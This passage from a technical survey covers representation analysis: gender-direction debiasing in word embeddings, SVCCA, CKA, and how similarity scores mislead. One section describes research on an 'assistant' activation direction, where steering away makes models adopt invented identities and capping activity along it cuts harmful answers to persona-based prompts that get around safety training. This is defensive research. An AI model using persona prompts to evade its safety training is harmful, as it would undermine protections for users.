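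$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert} .$$

Equalizing then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along $g$. If $\nu$ is the average of the pair with its component along $g$ removed, the two words become

$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\; g .$$

After equalizing, a neutralized word such as "babysit" is equally far from "grandmother" and "grandfather". But equalizing also erases legitimate differences between the paired words, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb for exempting something from a new rule.

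To test the result, they generated pairs of words that differ in roughly the same direction as "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged whether each pair reflected a gender stereotype. At least half the workers saw a stereotype in 19% of the top 150 pairs before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

Unlike Elman, Bolukbasi and colleagues altered the vectors along their component and checked the effect. The check is partly circular, because "she" and "he" differ only along $g$ once they have been equalized, and neutralized words don't differ along $g$. The program must therefore give every pair of neutralized words a score of zero, whatever other gender associations remain in the embedding.

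### What remained after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for those other associations. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words, judged by their original projections, and left out words that are gendered by definition. They then split the debiased vectors into two groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm that uses no labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

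In a second test, they trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to predict the original bias of the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 98.3% before debiasing and 88.9% after, compared with 50% for guessing. They found much the same with a different debiasing method, which tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training. Clustering reached 85.6% accuracy and the classifier 96.5%.

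The similarity of two word vectors $w$ and $v$ of length 1 is the sum of the products of their components along perpendicular directions, and the gender direction $g$ contributes only $(w \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$. If both cosines are 0.08, that contribution is 0.0064, so removing it barely changes the similarity. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist" even though neither is now closer to "she" than to "he".

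These results refute the idea that one direction holds all the information about gender (*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites later work that puts this information in hundreds of directions), but they don't show that the direction was spurious. Gonen and Goldberg themselves use the he–she direction to decide which words are biased, and conclude that it measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

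Some of what remains may be topic rather than gender. The female-biased words included "sew" and "diets", and the male-biased words included "teammates" and "knee_surgery", so an algorithm could sort the words accurately by separating domestic life from sport. The distinction between topic and gender would matter little for a program that screens job applications, since it could still use such topics to favor men.

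### Directions in current language models

In language models, as in Elman's networks, a word's activation vector depends on its context. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, therefore averaged each word's vector over 6,000 sentences. They applied the pair-centred method to four models, using all ten original pairs except Mary–John. The first component explained 32% to 42% of the variance. They also tried random pairs of real words in one of the models and found no such dominant component.

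They then tested the direction on 470 first names, having used no names to find it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier given only a name's position along the direction predicted the name's usual gender correctly 75.2% of the time, about as well as one given the whole vector (75.5%). In Mistral 7B, accuracy was 67.8% with the direction alone and 74.0% with the whole vector. The second component predicted gender at close to chance in most of the models.

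This shows that the direction carries information about gender, but not that the models use it. To study behavior, An and colleagues swapped the names in biographies and asked the models to predict the person's occupation. They changed the prompt, not the activity along the direction, and concluded that using the direction to detect bias reliably "remains challenging".

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did change the activity. They asked three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as "consultant", "bard" and "ghost". They averaged the activations for each role, subtracted the mean over roles and ran PCA. Subtracting the mean was appropriate because they wanted to know how the roles differ, not what they share.

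In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling a helpful assistant. The models' default persona lay near one end of this component but near the middle of the other leading ones. For their main experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, the default assistant's average activation minus the average over roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

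Adding a vector that pointed away from the assistant end of this direction during text generation made the models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, invented a human life story. Adding a vector that pointed towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training. The same experiments with the first principal component gave similar results.

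A large push could, however, create a state the model would never reach by itself. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, which acts only when the activity along the direction $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0) .$$

This restores the activity to $\tau$ and leaves the rest of the activation vector $h$ unchanged. Applying it to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. This is better evidence that the models' own movements along the direction affect their behavior.

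The principal component worked less well for this purpose. In a related model, Llama 3.1 70B, it did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and steering with it gave ambiguous results. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of averages, because the first component is not guaranteed to have the same meaning in every model.

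## SVCCA and the comparison of whole layers, 2017 onwards

Hidden units don't correspond between two networks trained from different random weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, for example, found no way to pair up the units of their NETtalk networks. Units also don't correspond between two layers of a single network, which often differ in size. Running PCA on each network separately doesn't solve the problem, because the first components of the two networks may not represent the same thing.

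Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis in *SVCCA* (2017). The method reduces the comparison of two layers to a single number between 0 and 1.

### Layers as subspaces

SVCCA starts from the same table of activations as PCA, but Raghu and colleagues read it by columns instead of rows. Each column holds one unit's responses to every input in a dataset. Raghu's *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (2017) uses the example of 50 images, where each unit becomes a list of 50 numbers, or a vector in a space with one axis per image. A layer is then the subspace that its units span, which is the set of all weighted sums of their vectors.

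Two networks that process the same images share this space even though they have no units in common. So one can measure how far the two subspaces overlap instead of matching individual units. SVCCA does this in four steps.

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the two layers in centred tables $X$ and $Y$.
2. Apply SVD to each table and keep the leading directions that together hold 99% of its variance.
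3. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the two trimmed tables.
4. Average the resulting correlations.

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. If $a$ and $b$ are the weights, the first canonical correlation is

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b} \frac{a^{\top} \Sigma_{XY}\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top} \Sigma_{XX}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top} \Sigma_{YY}\, b}} ,$$

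where $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariance matrices of the two layers and $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds the covariances between units of one and units of the other. The second pair of sums maximizes the same quantity while remaining uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the smaller layer runs out of directions. If that layer has $c$ directions, the SVCCA score is

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \rho_i .$$

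Unlike PCA, CCA ignores how much variance a direction has. Suppose a second network had a single hidden unit that computed the same difference as the output of the two-unit network described earlier. CCA would match that unit to the 20% component with a correlation of 1.

CCA ignores how much variance a direction carries, which is also why SVD comes first. Raghu and colleagues imagine a layer A with 50 directions and two layers, B and C, with 200 each. Both contain the 50 directions of A, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations whether A is compared with B or with C. If the noise is faint, SVD will cut B down to about 50 directions and leave C with 200. The averaged score is still 1 in both comparisons, because it divides by the size of the smaller layer. To tell B from C, an analyst would have to look at how many directions remain after SVD.

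### What the first experiments found

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Raghu and colleagues trained two such networks from different random weights and used SVCCA to find the directions they shared. They then projected a layer's activity onto the leading directions and measured accuracy without retraining. In a layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Random sets of units had to be much larger to match that accuracy.

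The useful directions were also spread across many units. Keeping only the 100 units most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions themselves.

This intervention is stronger evidence than Elman's plots. It shows that the network can do without most of its directions, at least on images like those in the test, but not that SVCCA is the best way to find the ones it needs. A reviewer for NIPS, which accepted the paper, asked why the method used CCA on two networks instead of PCA on one, and wanted PCA as a baseline. The published comparison uses only single units as baselines. In a related experiment on compressing layers, Raghu and colleagues got better results by applying CCA to a layer and the network's own outputs than to two separately trained networks. With that version they reduced each of the final five layers to 0.35 of its size with hardly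 any loss. Agreement between networks is therefore a less reliable guide to what a network needs than correlation with its own outputs.

Raghu and colleagues next compared each layer during training with every layer at the end of training. In both a convolutional network and a residual network, which has extra connections that skip layers, the layers near the input generally settled first. This suggested a method they called Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one after another, from the input upward, at evenly spaced times. It saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

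The same reviewer wondered whether early layers in a convolutional network settle first only because they have fewer weights. The appendix to *SVCCA* reports a similar order in a recurrent network trained on text, so the number of weights is less likely to be the whole explanation. Two other reviewers asked for larger datasets.

The largest network in the paper was a residual network trained on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection. Convolutional layers this large have too many units for ordinary CCA, so Raghu and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits the covariance matrices into small blocks that a computer can handle separately. They then measured how strongly each layer correlated with the output units for five classes, "fire truck" and four dog breeds. The correlation rose at an earlier layer for "fire truck" than for the dogs. The two terriers had nearly identical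 curves, as did the husky and the Eskimo dog.

Raghu later said that the network learned fire trucks "faster", but the plot compares the layers of a trained network, not stages of training. With a single output unit on one side, CCA finds the weighted sum of a layer's units that best predicts that output. The curves therefore show at which layers information about a class becomes easy to read off. The plot covers five hand-picked classes, which is a small sample to generalize from.

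### Invariance and the number of inputs

Raghu and colleagues describe SVCCA as invariant to affine transformations, which mix and rescale a layer's units and add constants to them. They mean transformations that can be undone. This invariance would be useful because the next layer's weights can undo such a change and leave the network's output unchanged.

Reversibly mixing a layer's units doesn't affect CCA, which searches over every weighted sum of the units, because the same sums are still available. But it can change which directions the SVD step keeps. Suppose a layer has two directions with variances 100 and 0.5. The first holds 99.5% of the total, so a 99% threshold drops the second. If the second direction is stretched tenfold and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the output is unchanged, but the variance of that direction is now 50, a third of the total, and SVD keeps it.

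The score can change a great deal as a result. Compare this layer with another that contains the first direction and, with equal variance, one unrelated to either. Before the stretch, SVCCA compares a single direction with its exact match and gives 1. Afterwards the two correlations are 1 and 0, and the score is 0.5. (The appendix applies the 99% threshold to the sum of the singular values instead of the variances. That rule would keep the second direction in both cases, but the same problem arises if its variance starts at 0.005.)

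A batch normalization layer only shifts and rescales the units before it, so a similarity score invariant to those changes would be exactly 1 between the two layers. Raghu and colleagues report an SVCCA score slightly below 1, and explain that the rescaling changes which directions hold 99% of the variance.

CCA's invariance makes it uninformative when there are too few inputs. With only two inputs, a centred unit has the values $r$ and $-r$, so any two units that each respond differently to the two inputs have a correlation of 1 or -1. More generally, a layer with at least as many independent units as there are inputs can reproduce any list of responses as a weighted sum of its units. Two such layers span the same space, so CCA returns perfect correlations whatever the networks have learned.

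Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that no score invariant to invertible linear transformations can give a meaningful comparison when the layers have more units than there are inputs. Some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images, so collecting more inputs isn't always practical. Trimming with SVD reduces the number of directions, but the result then depends on the threshold.

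### Weighting directions by variance

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) made the first major revision to SVCCA in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They concluded that the corresponding directions were mostly noise and that a plain average gave them too much weight.

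Their projection-weighted CCA replaces the average with a weighted sum. Let $h_i$ be the $i$-th canonical direction in the first layer, written as a list of values over the inputs, and $z_j$ the responses of unit $j$. The weight of direction $i$ is proportional to

$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \sum_j \left| h_i \cdot z_j \right| ,$$

so a direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the layer's activity. In a test with artificial data, the weighted score stayed fairly steady as Morcos and colleagues replaced shared signal with noise, while the plain average fell sharply and SVCCA came in between. But they had made the noise weaker than the signal, which favours a method that gives weak directions less weight.

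They then trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with a fixed set of random labels, which a network can only memorize. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than the networks trained on random labels were. The networks trained on random labels were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels.

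Wider networks also resembled each other more, and the correlation between test accuracy and distance was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity might therefore predict accuracy. They compared equal numbers of filters from each network, so the size of the tables doesn't explain the result. But width could have raised both accuracy and similarity. The correlation would be much more useful if it also held among networks of the same width.

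Kornblith and colleagues departed further from CCA. They argued that a score should ignore rotations of a layer and a uniform change of scale, but not the stretching of individual directions, because training by gradient descent is itself sensitive to such stretching. Their method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), asks whether two layers agree about which inputs are similar. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F} ,$$

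where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Writing $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ for the variances along the principal components of the two layers, and $r_{ij}$ for the correlation between component $i$ of one and component $j$ of the other, gives

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}} .$$

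Each match between components thus counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one in the same position. They excluded the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

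| Score | Correct layer identified |
|---|---|
| CCA, plain average | 1.4% |
| SVCCA, plain average | 9.9% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

No other SVCCA threshold that Kornblith and colleagues tried revealed the order of the layers. The result was much less one-sided for Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. With activations from 75,804 words and word pieces, all the methods did far better than chance, and plain CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points measured in each layer.

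Linear CKA gives more weight to components with higher variance, which helps it match layers but can also make its scores misleading. Suppose two networks each have a hidden layer with two components, of variance 4 and 1, and each network's output depends only on the smaller component. If the networks share the larger component and their smaller ones are unrelated, linear CKA is 16/17, or 0.94, although their outputs are unrelated. If they share only the smaller component, their outputs match but linear CKA is 1/17, or 0.06. Plain CCA gives 0.5 in both cases.

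### When similarity scores mislead

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt looked for such failures in the language model BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a change as detectable once it was larger, as measured by the score, than the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

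CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components had been removed. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Projection-weighted CCA detected the change after about 55% of the components had been removed, when accuracy was still 75%. But it failed a different test, because it rated the seventh layers of two models with different seeds as less similar to each other than the seventh layer was to any other layer in the same model.

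An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, did reasonably well on both tests. It rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Ding and colleagues found that it also performed consistently in a larger set of comparisons, although in one group of tests no measure did significantly better than chance.

Similarity scores are also hard to compare between networks of different sizes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA tends to give wider layers higher scores even when the layers are unrelated, because its baseline grows with the ratio of units to inputs. Deeper networks similarly tend to score higher when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because more pairs give more chances of a high score.

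Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its rows no longer correspond to those of the other, and recompute the score many times. Only a score above what shuffling usually produces counts as similarity. They applied this test to the claim that networks trained on images and on text converge on a common representation as they grow. Most of the convergence measured with scores such as CKA disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbors remained.

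Low similarity can also mislead. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied linear networks with one hidden layer, where the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. Replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden activity but not the output. They used this kind of freedom to build a network that solves its task while its hidden activations form the outline of an elephant.

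CCA would ignore the change made by $Q$, whereas CKA might not. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function. But a CCA score can also fall when the hidden layer carries irrelevant information that the output weights cancel. Braun and colleagues found that good generalization doesn't rule out these arbitrary representations, but robustness to noise in the weights does. Similar representations in trained networks may therefore reflect robustness as well as a shared function.

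### Features computed equally well

SVCCA discards directions with little variance, and projection-weighted CCA and CKA give them less weight. All three methods, like PCA, therefore rest on the assumption that such directions matter less. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested that assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training networks on features that were equally important to the task.

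In the simplest experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a four-layer network learned to compute two features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were independent, and each had its own output. The network computed both perfectly, even on new examples, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

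A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

They also confirmed that the network used both features. For each feature, they took the difference between the activity predicted with the feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could reverse the network's output for that feature on every example without affecting its output for the other. The hard feature required a smaller change, so the network was more sensitive to the direction with less variance.

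Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the variance over more directions. Rare features also had less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. The bias isn't universal. In residual networks trained to report the color, shape and texture of single objects, shape had the most variance, although color was easier to learn. In some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature had slightly more variance than the easy one.

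Lampinen and colleagues then compared networks using representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares the similarities between inputs. Two networks trained on the same kind of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. They did not test SVCCA, which should be less prone to this problem. Its 99% threshold would keep most of a feature with 5% of the variance, and its plain average wouldn't give the feature less weight for being weak. But a feature with well under 1% of the variance could be lost entirely.

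Lampinen and colleagues point out that variance can't simply be ignored, because many low-variance directions are noise. In their two-feature network, the output can depend on at most two directions of the last hidden layer, so the others don't affect the network's behavior.

A high score also doesn't show what two layers have in common. SVCCA returns the matched directions as well as their average correlation, and Raghu interpreted the strongest ones by plotting them against images sorted by class label. One pair gave negative values for class 8, and another gave positive values for classes 2 and 7.

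The SVCCA score also cannot show that either network uses the shared directions. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that SVCCA depends only on the activations, so Bullinaria's objection that PCA ignores the output weights applies to SVCCA too. Interventions would help show which directions a network uses, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that a feature these methods miss may never be tested.
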